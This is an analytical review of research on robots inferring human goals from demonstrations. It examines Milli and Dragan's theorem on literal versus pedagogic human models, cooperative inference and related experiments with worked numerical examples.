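| Person actually present | Pedagogic, perfect | Pedagogic, noisy | Literal, perfect | Literal, noisy |
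|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, perfect | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

The person's behaviour matters more than the robot's expectations. When the person is teaching, a robot that expects a perfect literal person does as well as robots designed for teachers. Only the robot that expects a noisy literal person misses much of the lesson, perhaps because it dismisses informative choices as mistakes. The benefit of expecting a teacher therefore depends on what the robot would otherwise have assumed about noise.

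Differences of a few points probably mean little. In the third row, a robot designed for a different person scores 74%, while the robot designed for exactly this person scores 70%, even though the second is by definition the best response and should score at least as high.

Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers described one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching. The student did better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better than the observer with five recipes and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student.

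Many participants reported behaving similarly with both robots, and one said she tried to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If these reports are accurate, both robots received similar teaching, and the one that expected to be taught made better use of it. But the labels may have affected people's ratings, and each person tried each robot only once at each level of difficulty.

### Climbing the ladder together

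If a robot learns better by assuming that its demonstrator is teaching, it might learn better still by assuming that the demonstrator takes this assumption into account. Research on cooperative inference studies what happens when this reasoning is repeated. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) defines cooperative inference with two equations. The learner's belief in each hypothesis depends on how likely the teacher would be to choose the data to teach it, and the teacher's choice of data depends on what the learner would believe after seeing it.

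When all hypotheses, and all choices of data, are equally likely beforehand, solving the equations takes only repeated division. H0's probabilities in the grass example make a small table:

| | "Allowed" is true | "Forbidden" is true |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pavement | 1/2 | 1 |

Dividing each row by its sum gives R0's beliefs (1/3 and 2/3 after pavement, for example). Dividing each column of this new table by its sum then gives H1's choices. Repeating the row step gives R1, repeating the column step gives H2, and so on. Mathematicians call this procedure Sinkhorn scaling. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) extends the result to unequal priors.

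Yang and colleagues measure success by the average probability that the learner assigns to the truth. In the grass example, this is 2/3 for H0 with R0, 4/5 for H1 with R1 and 6/7 for H2 with R2, and it approaches 1 as the levels rise.

For a table with as many actions as hypotheses, Yang and colleagues prove that the process ends in perfect communication only if there is exactly one way to pair each hypothesis with its own action without using a zero entry. Here "forbidden" can only go with pavement, which leaves grass for "allowed". But the table for the noisier H0, who strays onto forbidden grass 12% of the time, has no zeros, so both pairings are possible. With mistakes this frequent, deeper reasoning raises the average probability assigned to the truth from 58% to only 61%, even in the limit.

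The calculation also assumes that teacher and learner move through the levels of reasoning together. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020), which applies the idea to lessons of several rounds, makes this assumption explicit. Its teacher and learner update a common table, and the learner's initial prior is common knowledge.

Suppose instead that the person stops at H1 while the robot reasons to the limit. When she takes the pavement, the robot is certain that the grass is forbidden, although there is a 1/5 chance that it is allowed. If a shortcut across the grass gains 1 when allowed and loses 0.1 when forbidden, taking it is worth 1/5 − 4/5 × 0.1 = 0.12 on average. R1 takes the shortcut, but the robot that reasons to the limit does not. More generally, R1 has the correct beliefs about H1, so no robot that reasons further can get a higher reward with her on average.

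Yang and colleagues' measure would not reveal the problem. The deeper robot scores 0.875 with H1, while R1 scores only 0.8, because the measure rewards confidence and barely penalizes a robot for being certain and wrong.

The person can sometimes benefit from teaching more even if the robot doesn't expect it. For example, H2 crosses permitted grass more often than H1, and R0 interprets this correctly. But a signal that works only by convention, like the colour of a button, is useless unless the robot shares the convention.

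### Two teachers and two learners

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tested teaching on a harder task, in which simulated robot arms arranged three coloured blocks into 35 configurations. Both teacher and learner were artificial.

Both teachers learned to reach every goal, but the pedagogical teacher also earned a bonus whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its own movements. When the red and green blocks started close together, the naive teacher gave the same demonstration for "blue next to red" and "all three together". The pedagogical teacher moved the red block to the blue one for the first goal and the blue block to the other two for the second. In situations chosen to be ambiguous, 64% of the naive teacher's demonstrations did not distinguish between the two goals, compared with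 9% of the pedagogical teacher's.

The literal learner inferred that the teacher's goal was the one that would have made the learner itself act that way. The "pragmatic" learner did the same, but it also received a bonus for recognising its own goals from its own movements. Each score in the table is the success rate for inferring the goal multiplied by the success rate for reaching it.

| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 500 | 1,000 |
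|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Naive, pragmatic | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, the best pair scored four times as high as the worst, and changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. This is not direct evidence for R1, because the pragmatic learner did not expect to be taught. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues state that neither agent had a model of the other. That may be why the learner improved so much even with a naive teacher. The results show that a learner benefits from making its own behaviour easy to interpret, but they don't show what it would gain by assuming that the teacher had done the same.

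### What a large assistance game assumes

Most of these games have only a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger game, in which it helps a player build a house in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the player wants.

Their model of the person is essentially literal. In the formal definition, her choices depend only on the state of the world and her goal, not on what the assistant believes. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions, trained a neural network to imitate them, and combined it with a search for actions that earn reward. They then trained the assistant to respond as well as possible to this fixed model. A human assistant was present in half of the sessions, so if the builders did any teaching, the network could have learned to imitate it.

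The imitation was essential, because models that only maximised reward, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions very poorly and built much faster than people do. With the combined model, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the simulated person took from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant.

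The assistant also learned to generalise from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra layer. A pedagogic model would predict this, because a teacher who breaks one block is showing what to do with the others. But a literal model can explain it too, since someone who wants one block gone from the top of a wall probably wants a lower wall.

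## What does the robustness theorem prove, and what does it leave open?

A robot that expects a teacher can learn more from one, but its designer often can't tell whether a particular person will teach. Milli and Dragan therefore ask which mistake is worse: interpreting a teacher literally, or interpreting a literal person as a teacher. One might expect the answer to depend on the task. They prove a ranking, Claim 2.1 in their paper, that holds in every common-payoff game:

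U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

A robot that wrongly assumes the person is literal always earns at least as much reward as one that wrongly assumes the person is pedagogic. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust to a wrong model of the person, and they suggest that it may be safer. The ranking of the two mistakes follows from their definitions, but it supports their suggestion only under one meaning of "safer".

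### The proof

Each inequality changes one player and keeps the other fixed.

1. U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0). The person is H1 in both pairs. R1 is by definition the best response to H1, so no robot earns more with her. This step assumes that R1 has a correct model of H1 and makes the best possible use of it.
2. U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0). The robot is R0 in both pairs. H1 is an improving response to R0, so she earns at least as much with it as H0 does. This step assumes that teaching helps, or at least does no harm.
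3. U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1). The person is H0 in both pairs. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 can't earn more with her. This step assumes that R0 has a correct model of H0 and makes the best possible use of it.

Steps 2 and 3 show that R0 with a teacher earns at least as much as R1 with a literal person. Neither step uses R1's assumption that the person is teaching, so the result would hold for any other robot in R1's place, including one that ignored the demonstration and guessed.

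Milli and Dragan say R1 always does worse with a literal person than R0 does with a teacher, but the inequalities allow ties. In the grass example, steps 1 and 3 are ties if the robot only has to name the likelier reward function, because the two robots are then equally accurate with each person.

Only step 2 relies on the common payoff. If the person and the robot had different payoffs, she could raise her own while lowering the robot's. Step 2 also depends on what the payoff includes. In Milli and Dragan's version of learning from demonstrations, only the robot's performance in the second phase counts, so a long detour to teach the robot doesn't lower the payoff. If her time counted too, a teacher who thought only about the robot's beliefs could leave the pair worse off than H0 would, and step 2 would fail.

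### The grass example in numbers

Milli and Dragan give no payoffs for the grass example, so the numbers here and in later examples are new calculations from their definitions. Suppose the robot reports a probability for each reward function, and its payoff is the natural log of the probability it gave to the true one. A robot that is certain and right scores 0, one that assigns 1/2 to each candidate scores −0.693, and one that is certain and wrong scores minus infinity.

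When H0 is paired with R0 and the grass is allowed, she crosses it half the time, and R0 then scores 0. The other half of the time she takes the pavement, R0 gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3, and it scores ln(1/3) = −1.099, so the average is −0.549. If the grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement and R0 scores ln(2/3) = −0.405. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected score is −0.477. The same calculation for the other pairs, with the teacher at α = 1, gives this table.

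| | R0 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | −0.340 | −0.313 |
| H0 | −0.477 | −0.514 |

The scores follow the predicted ranking: −0.313, −0.340, −0.477, −0.514.

The theorem applies to this score because a robot maximises its expected log score by reporting exactly what it believes, so R0 and R1 are best responses. It doesn't apply to every measure of success. On Yang and colleagues' measure, which rewards overconfidence, R1 scores higher with H0 than R0 does (0.70 against 0.67), which contradicts step 3.

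### Two explanations from Rohin Shah

Rohin Shah, who had commented on a draft of Milli and Dragan's paper, discussed it in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019. He wrote that he had found the theorem quite unintuitive at first, even though it is only two lines long, and offered two ways of understanding the results.

His first explanation puts the proof into words. R0's designer builds it to work with H0, and H1 adapts her behaviour to work with R0. R0 is therefore connected by design to both humans, which explains why it does reasonably well with both. R1 has such a connection only with H1, so there is no reason to expect it to do well with H0.

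On this explanation, the literal robot has the advantage because it is one level lower, not because it is literal. Milli and Dragan note that the proof works for any level k and the level above it. If every person the robot might meet is either H1 or H2, the same theorem favours R1 over R2. So a designer who thinks that even the least helpful user will teach a little could cite the theorem in favour of a pedagogic robot.

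Shah's second explanation is that R0 expects a wider range of behaviour than R1. R0 assumes that a person might follow any of the nearly optimal paths to her goal, while R1 expects her to follow the ones that communicate it best. Because R0 spreads its probability over more paths, it changes its beliefs less after seeing any one of them, so a wrong model does less damage. In the grass example, R0 predicts that someone free to cross the grass would still take the pavement half the time, while R1 predicts that she would do so only a quarter of the time. R1 therefore treats a walk on the pavement as stronger evidence that she isn't free to cross the grass.

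Shah offered this as an interpretation of Milli and Dragan's experimental results, and neither model's breadth appears in the proof. H1 isn't always the more predictable of the two humans, and when she is less predictable, the theorem's assumptions can fail.

### From the ranking to a choice of robot

A designer chooses the robot but not the person who will use it, so the useful comparisons are between R0 and R1 with the same person. R0 does better than R1 with H0, and worse with H1. Milli and Dragan emphasise the comparison between the two mistakes, R0 with H1 and R1 with H0, which changes both the person and the robot. The difference in results could therefore come from the person, so it doesn't show which robot is better.

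The two mistakes differ in score by −0.340 − (−0.514) = 0.174. Of this, 0.137 is due to the person, because R0 scores that much higher with H1 than with H0. Only the remaining 0.037 comes from replacing R1 with R0.

The ranking does imply that R0's worst case over H0 and H1 is at least as good as R1's. By step 2, R0 gets its lower payoff with H0. By step 3, R1 gets no more than that with H0, so its worst case can't be better. In fact, no robot has a better worst case over these two people, because none can get a higher payoff with H0 than R0 does.

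The theorem is a reason to choose R0 if the designer's priority is a guaranteed minimum. But R0's worst case occurs when its model of the person is right. The worst-case criterion selects R0 because the literal human, H0, is harder to learn from than the pedagogic one, and R0 is the best robot for H0. It would select R0 even if 99% of users were pedagogic, no matter how much worse R0 did with them than a robot designed for pedagogic users.

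Milli and Dragan also point out that R0's two payoffs lie between R1's two, so R0's score depends less on which human it is paired with. In the example, R0's score varies by 0.137 and R1's by 0.201. Low sensitivity has little value by itself, though. A robot that ignored every demonstration and always answered fifty-fifty would score −0.693 with both people, which is below R1's worst score.

We can also compare the mistakes by regret, the payoff lost by using a robot that misinterprets the person instead of one suited to them. Regret separates the effect of the robot's wrong assumption from the difficulty of learning from that person, so it more directly measures which misinterpretation is worse. R0's regret with a teacher is the first gap in the ranking, U(H1, R1) − U(H1, R0). R1's regret with a literal person is the last gap, U(H0, R0) − U(H0, R1). The theorem shows that neither gap is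 negative, but it doesn't show which is larger.

In the grass example, R1's regret is 0.037 and R0's is 0.027, so a designer who wanted to minimize the largest possible regret would choose R0. But R0 can do worse than R1 in other games. In Malik and colleagues' cooking game with noisy people, the literal robot, R0, lost 22 percentage points with a teacher, while the pedagogic robot, R1, lost 7 with a literal person. R0 also has the larger regret for some starting beliefs in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game.

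If the designer can estimate the probability p that a person will teach, she can compare average payoffs. R1 gains its advantage over R0 with probability p and suffers its disadvantage with probability 1 − p, so it is better on average when

p > R1's regret / (R1's regret + R0's regret)

For the grass example, this threshold is 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.027), or about 0.57. R1 is the better choice if more than 57% of the people it meets are teachers, even though its worst case is worse and its regret is larger.

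The threshold depends on how strongly R1 expects people to teach. The next table repeats the calculation with more decisive teachers. In each row, R1 expects exactly the kind of teacher that row describes.

| Teacher | R1's regret with H0 | R0's regret with the teacher | R1 is better on average if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 0.037 | 0.027 | 0.57 |
| α = 2 | 0.170 | 0.090 | 0.65 |
| Always the most informative route | infinite | 0.203 | no value below 1 |

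The last row describes the teacher in Milli and Dragan's figure. An R1 that assumes this teacher can become certain of something false after one walk, and the log score sets no limit on the penalty for that. Both regrets grow as the teacher becomes more decisive, but R1's grows faster. So a designer who is going to assume a teacher has good reason to assume a fairly indecisive one.

### When teaching makes things worse

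Only step 2 of the proof depends on how H1 behaves, and the usual formula for H1 doesn't guarantee that this step holds. Suppose a person is equally likely to want coffee or tea, and the robot watches what she reaches for first. Whichever drink she wants, H0 reaches for its container (the coffee jar or the tea tin) 98% of the time and for a mug the other 2%. R0 is certain which drink she wants after seeing the jar or the tin, and considers both equally likely after seeing the mug. If it has to name the drink and guesses when it can't tell, it is right 99% of the time.

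H1 chooses each action in proportion to R0's resulting belief in the truth. When she wants coffee, this belief is 1 after the jar, 1/2 after the mug and 0 after the tin, so she reaches for the jar with probability 2/3 and for the mug with probability 1/3. R0 is now right with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, or 83%. Although H1 is supposed to be teaching, she is much less informative than H0, who just wants a drink, and U(H1, R0) is lower than U(H0, R0).

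R1 draws the same conclusions as R0 in this game because both kinds of drinker are equally likely to reach for the mug. H2 would therefore behave exactly like H1, and moving further up the ladder would never recover the lost accuracy. Milli and Dragan write that, in theory, the two players always gain by moving further up, but this is true only if each new human is an improving response.

A small change to the example reverses the worst-case result as well. Suppose H0 reaches for the mug 2% of the time when she wants coffee and 6% of the time when she wants tea. When the human reaches for the mug, R0 then assigns tea a probability of 75%. H1 reaches for the mug 20% of the time for coffee and 43% for tea, so R1 assigns tea a probability of only 68%. With H0, both robots have a log score of about −0.02. With H1, R0 scores −0.200 and R1 scores −0.197, so R1 now has a slightly better worst case.

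A sensible teacher would not reach for the mug a third of the time. The teacher in the example does so because the proportional rule treats an action that leaves R0 undecided as half as good as one that convinces it. In the first version of the example, H1 becomes at least as informative as H0 only when α is above about 5.6. The example is therefore weak evidence about people, whose demonstrations did help learners in Ho and colleagues' experiments. But it shows that a designer has to check the theorem's condition before applying the theorem to a formula.

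Milli and Dragan say that researchers usually make the probabilities of H1's choices proportional to the exponential of R0's belief instead, and they use this form in their own experiments. As written, that formula fails the condition in the grass example. A route that leaves R0 with no belief in the truth still gets a weight of exp(0) = 1, so H1 crosses forbidden grass about 34% of the time. R0's accuracy falls from 75% with H0 to 66% with this H1. The experimental version also has parameters for noise and for how much H1 cares about teaching, and suitable values would make her choices more reliable.

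Linguists have found the same problem in models of conversation. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a speaker chooses words to inform a literal listener, and a more sophisticated listener takes this into account. If no word costs more effort than another, the equations are the same as those for H1 and R1. Several researchers had conjectured, on the basis of simulations, that each further round of this reasoning improves communication. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that it may not. The listener's step can't lower the expected log score, for the same reason as in steps 1 and 3 of Milli and Dragan's proof. But the speaker's step maximises

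entropy of her choices + α × expected log score

where the entropy measures how random her choices are once we know what she means. She can therefore raise the total by choosing more randomly while the listener understands less. In a simulation with three meanings and three words, the expected score fell with α = 0.9 and rose with α = 1.2.

This formula also gives a simple test for step 2. H1's total is at least as high as H0's, so if her choices are no more random than H0's, her expected score must be at least as high too. Zaslavsky and colleagues state the extreme case, in which the speaker starts out as random as the meanings of the words allow, so the expected score can't fall. H0 is this random in the grass example, where she chooses evenly between the routes open to her, but the coffee drinker isn't, because she nearly always does the same thing. Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that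 earlier simulations missed the problem because they usually started from very random speakers.

The test connects Shah's two explanations. When H0 is at least as random as H1, teaching by this formula improves the log score, and the link between H1 and R0 in his first explanation holds. When H1 is more random, step 2 may fail, and R1 may change its beliefs less than R0 does. This happened in the second version of the drinks example, where R1's belief in tea stopped at 68%.

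### People who are neither H0 nor H1

The theorem covers two people who are exactly one level apart, but not all the levels at once. For example, H2 improves on H1 when paired with R1, but the definitions don't guarantee that she does well with R0, which may not interpret her signals the way R1 does. The theorem also doesn't cover people whose behavior doesn't match any level.

Suppose a person always keeps to the pavement because she is pulling a heavy suitcase. Her walk contains no information about the rule, so the right belief in "forbidden" is still 1/2. R0 moves to 2/3 and R1 to 4/5. Both are wrong, but R0 is closer, with an expected log score of −0.752 compared with −0.916 for R1. More generally, if a person never steps on forbidden grass, R0 scores better than R1 (at α = 1) whenever she would take the pavement more than about 36% of the time with the grass allowed, whatever her reasons.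 R1 scores better if she would take it less often than that, even if she is more decisive than the teacher in its model.

The robot that updates less does better when people are less informative than expected, and worse when they are more informative. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) finds a similar asymmetry for robots that misjudge what a person can do. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates the person's abilities learns the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them learns nothing from the demonstrations. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) counts a wrong assumption about how much people teach as one of several kinds of misspecification. It studies mistakes about which options the person had, finds that some are more harmful than others, and suggests that designers might deliberately err towards the less harmful ones. Choosing R0 because it infers too little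 rather than too much would apply the same idea, though a robot that learns too little may also fail to help.

Many errors affect both robots, because R1's model of a teacher starts from R0's model of a literal person. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who plans only a few steps ahead, so she goes to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. Replacing R1 with R0 doesn't remove that assumption.

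R0 is also not robust to small errors in general. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the conditions under which a model tolerates small deviations in behaviour, and shows that none of the three main models meets them, including the Boltzmann model that R0 normally uses.

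Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but they first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions. For any set of demonstrations and any model of the person, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as they like in every situation. Yet the robot's squared error in inferring that person's reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. They consider this case unlikely in practice because the construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot observed.

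Hong and colleagues then prove that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model of it. The number c comes from a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less attractive to the person, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. The condition holds for many natural biases, but they also give a simple navigation task where it fails. When it holds, improving the model of the person also lowers the bound on the reward error.

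The measure of divergence becomes infinite if the model rules out something the person does. This gives some support, independent of the ladder, to Shah's preference for broad models. A robot that expects the decisive teacher rules out a walk on the pavement when the grass is allowed, but H0 takes that walk half the time. R0 never rules out anything H1 does. A broad model can still be wrong about which actions are likely, and then the bound depends on how wrong it is.

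Milli and Dragan write that the more compelling reason to choose R0 is that it is robust to the unknown ways people depart from both models. They base this on tests with human demonstrations, since the theorem covers only H0 and H1.

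## What happened when both robots learned from real people?

Milli and Dragan tested R0 and R1 on people who may fit neither model exactly, using demonstrations from the colour experiment by Ho and colleagues. One group had only done the task, while the other had tried to show a partner which colours were safe. R0 did better than R1 with both groups, even though R1 expects people to teach. However, R0's lead with the teaching group was not statistically significant.

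### What each robot expected

Both robots started with a probability of 1/8 for each of the eight reward functions. R0 expected the person to choose each move with probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a; r) / τ_L)

This is the Boltzmann formula with a temperature τ_L in place of 1/β, so a larger τ_L means a noisier person.

R1 modeled the demonstrator as the teacher in Ho and colleagues' 2018 model. This teacher adds a bonus of κ · (b′ − b) to her points when a move changes R0's belief in the true reward function from b to b′. She chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(Q′ / τ_P), where Q′ is the expected total of points and bonuses if she makes that move and acts optimally afterwards.

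Without discounting, the teaching bonuses along a path add up to κ times the overall rise in R0's belief, because the intermediate beliefs cancel out. That belief starts at 1/8 and can't exceed 1, so the bonuses can never total more than 7κ/8, however long the path is.

Milli and Dragan took their parameters from the 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues. They describe the pedagogic model as fitted to the human data, but Ho and colleagues chose the values so that simulated paths looked qualitatively like people's. They used a temperature of 0.08 to simulate people doing the task and 1 to simulate people demonstrating it. Their literal observer assumed a temperature of 3, so it expected far more mistakes than the simulated people made. Neither paper gives the value of κ.

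These temperatures also determine how much each robot learns from a single step. Suppose a person can step onto an orange tile or an equally convenient white one, and we ignore what happens later. The table shows what different models predict, with κ set to 10 for illustration.

| Model of the person | Steps on orange if it is safe | Steps on orange if it is dangerous | Increase in the odds that orange is safe after one step on it |
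|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, temperature 3 | 50% | 34% | 1.5 times |
| Literal, temperature 1 | 50% | 12% | 4.2 times |
| Pedagogic, temperature 1 | 60% | 8% | 7.3 times |

At a temperature of 3, one step on orange barely changes R0's estimate, but five steps raise the odds about sevenfold. That gives a teacher a reason to go back and forth over the same tiles, as many people in the Show group did.

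R1 infers much more than R0 from the same step, and more of the difference comes from the lower temperature than from the teaching bonus. An accidental step onto a dangerous tile would therefore affect R1's inferences more than R0's, partly because R1 assumes accidents are rarer. If Milli and Dragan's robots used these temperatures, their experiment compares assumptions about noise as well as teaching.

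Milli and Dragan use one symbol for the temperature of both the literal human and the literal robot, R0, and they don't say whether R0 used 3 or 0.08. At 0.08, one step on orange would make R0 almost certain of its answer, and more confident than the other robot.

### The order of the four pairs

After each demonstration, the robot chose the reward function to which it assigned the highest probability. Milli and Dragan measured how often this was the true one. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

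The measure gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a robot judged each colour correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 73% of the time. The measure also does not take confidence into account, so R1's overconfidence can lower its score only by changing which reward function it ranks highest.

Milli and Dragan plot the four accuracies without stating them in the text. From highest to lowest, the order was:

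1. R0 with people who were teaching
2. R1 with people who were teaching
3. R0 with people who were just doing the task
4. R1 with people who were just doing the task

The theorem predicts the same order, except that R1 should come first with teachers. The difference doesn't contradict the proof, because the people in the Show group were not H1.

Milli and Dragan report the significance of only two comparisons. In one, R0 with teachers was significantly more accurate than R1 with people doing the task. These pairings are the two mistakes in the theorem, so Milli and Dragan take the result as confirmation that mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one is worse than the reverse. But R0 could have been more accurate just because the teachers' demonstrations were more informative.

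The other reported comparison is between R0 and R1 with teachers, where R0's advantage was not significant. The paper doesn't say whether R0's advantage was significant with people doing the task. It therefore reports no significant advantage for R0 over R1 with either group, yet concludes that the robot should be literal regardless of how the person behaves. The ranking supports that conclusion, but the evidence is weaker than the ranking suggests.

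The size of the experiment limits what it could detect. Each group gave roughly 230 demonstrations. If a robot was right 80% of the time and every demonstration was independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But each participant gave eight demonstrations. If the robot always got a participant's eight demonstrations either all right or all wrong, the margin would be about 15 points. The true margin is probably in between. Milli and Dragan calculated 95% intervals by resampling the data, but they don't say whether they resampled people or individual demonstrations.

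Both robots saw the same demonstrations, so comparing them directly could be more precise. This comparison would need to count only the cases in which one robot was right and the other was wrong.

### Simulated people behaved as the theory predicts

Milli and Dragan repeated the comparison with demonstrations generated by the two models of the person. R1 did better than R0 when the demonstrations came from H1, the pedagogic model, so R1's poor result with the Show group must come from some difference between real teachers and H1.

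In the paper's later figures, R1 was right nearly 100% of the time with simulated teachers, while R0 was right less than 90% of the time. With real teachers, R1's lead of more than 10 points disappeared.

Milli and Dragan think this happened because some people in the Show group were not really teaching. R0's performance depends less on whether the human is literal or pedagogic, so a mixture of the two should affect it less. They tested this in two ways.

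### Some people teach and others don't

In Milli and Dragan's demonstration mixture, each demonstration comes entirely from either the literal model or the pedagogic model. To estimate the proportions, they checked which model described each participant better. The literal model was better for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic model was better for only 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching.

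These percentages correspond to 26 of 29 people and 21 of 30. Ho and colleagues report 29 people in each group after exclusions. Milli and Dragan may have kept one participant whom Ho and colleagues left out, but one person would hardly change the result.

When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of the demonstrations were pedagogic and 30% were literal, R1's accuracy fell to 90%, while R0's hardly changed. Accuracy in such a group is a weighted average. If R1 is right about 100% of the time with H1, it must be right about two-thirds of the time with H0:

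0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 67% = 90%

So R1 does substantially worse when a simulated person isn't teaching, but 30% is too few literal people to cancel its advantage with the rest. For example, if R0 scored 80% with everyone, R1 would score lower only if more than 60% of the supposed teachers were literal.

A participant may have been teaching even if the literal model describes her better. She might have taught in a way that the pedagogic model doesn't allow for, or cared less about her partner than the chosen κ implies. Both models used fixed parameters, so they couldn't adapt to her.

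Ho and colleagues did let the parameters vary, by fitting each participant separately. Their measure of how much the teaching model improves the fit would average about 3 if its three extra parameters were useless. It averaged 3.5 for people doing the task and 13.5 for people showing it. The standard deviation in the Show group was 8.8, so the teaching model probably added little for some people in that group. This fits Milli and Dragan's explanation but doesn't confirm the 30% figure.

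### A mixture within each demonstration

A person might also teach with some moves and simply head for the goal with others. Milli and Dragan's action mixture allows for this. Its probability for each move is

w · P_pedagogic(move) + (1 − w) · P_literal(move)

(They call the weight α, which in earlier examples stood for how decisively H1 teaches.)

With the same w for everyone in the Show group, w = 0.5 fitted best. Even w = 0.01 and w = 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model.

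A likely reason is that each model gives almost no probability to some of the moves people made. Suppose the literal model gives one move a probability of one in a billion, while the pedagogic model gives it 1/2. The probability of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its moves, so this one move makes the whole demonstration extremely improbable under the literal model. Putting only 1% of the weight on the pedagogic model raises the move's probability to at least 1/200. The large improvement at both ends therefore suggests that neither pure model would be safe to trust on every move, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people were switching between two strategies.

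R1 was still right 97% of the time when w was 0.5 for every simulated person. Its accuracy fell to 90% with the values of w that Milli and Dragan estimated for each participant. R0 was again unaffected.

The individual values tended to form two clusters, which could explain why they hurt R1 more than a common value of 0.5 did. If half of a person's moves follow the pedagogic model, a ten-move path will almost certainly include some pedagogic moves, and a few may be enough to identify the colours. If only 5% do, there is a 60% chance that the path will include none. R1 can apparently manage with people who teach half the time, but it has more trouble with people who hardly teach.

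### What the mixtures leave unexplained

Milli and Dragan see these simulations as support for their hypothesis, but point out that it is not the whole explanation. Both mixtures reduce R1's accuracy by about ten points, to 90%, and R1 still beats R0. With real people, R0 did at least as well as R1, so something else about real teachers must have reduced R1's advantage.

They attribute the rest to unknown ways in which people depart from the models, and argue that R0 is more robust to these too. The first claim is better supported. R1 clearly didn't gain what the simulations predicted, and the mixtures can't account for that. But the claim that R0 is more robust to these departures rests on a difference that wasn't significant, in one group of people. Because the departures were inferred by elimination, a designer also has little idea whether they will occur in another task.

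Ho and colleagues suggest one way real teachers might depart from their model, which assumes that a teacher knows exactly how each move will change the observer's belief. Real teachers rarely know this, and their uncertainty could affect how they teach. For example, a person who isn't sure her partner has noticed something might repeat it when a teacher in the model would move on.

R1's difficulties may also come partly from how its model is computed. Finding the best lesson requires planning over every combination of the person's position and the observer's belief. Ho and colleagues made this manageable by reducing the continuous range of beliefs to a limited number of points, so the predictions R1 uses for every likelihood are approximate. R0 has to solve only the ordinary problem of reaching the goal.

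Finally, the parameters may have been wrong for inferring rewards. Ho and colleagues chose them after looking at how these same participants behaved, which should have given R1 an advantage. But they were trying to produce realistic paths, and a model can do that without giving the most accurate conclusions about rewards. Milli and Dragan report only this one set of parameters, so we can't tell whether a slightly noisier R1 would have beaten R0.

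### How far the result might generalise

The task was unusually simple. The true reward function was always one of eight candidates, all equally common. A household robot might have to consider far more candidates and could leave out the true one.

The list of candidates also kept R0 from inferring that a teacher liked a safe colour just because they stepped on it repeatedly. The restriction on tile weights gave the same protection in Ho and colleagues' own IRL test. R1 needs this protection less because its model of teachers predicts this repetition. R0's good result with the Show group may therefore depend partly on which candidates the designers had already excluded.

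The participants in the Show group also believed that another person would learn from them. With a robot, people might teach more explicitly because they expect it to understand less, which could help R1 if its model matched the way they taught. Or they might give up on teaching and just do the task, which would favour R0. The experiment gives no evidence about which is more likely.

### Other tests with real demonstrations

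A brief search turned up no replication of Milli and Dragan's experiment. In the closest later test, *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues gave demonstrations from the same colour experiment to a literal observer and a "pragmatic" one that expected teaching. Both observers learned more from people showing the task than from people doing it.

Ho and colleagues also write that their simulated observers followed the same general pattern as their human observers, who were slightly more accurate when told to expect a teacher. This suggests that the pragmatic observer did a little better than the literal one, whereas Milli and Dragan found the reverse. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Ho and colleagues scored their observers by the average probability they gave to the correct answer for each colour. That measure can give a higher score to a more confident observer even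 when its best guess is no better.

They repeated the test with the jumper tiles. Watching someone show the task rather than just do it raised the literal observer's belief in the truth by 0.08 and the pragmatic observer's by 0.11. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The literal observer got most of the benefit of teaching without assuming that the person was teaching, as R0 did in Milli and Dragan's experiment.

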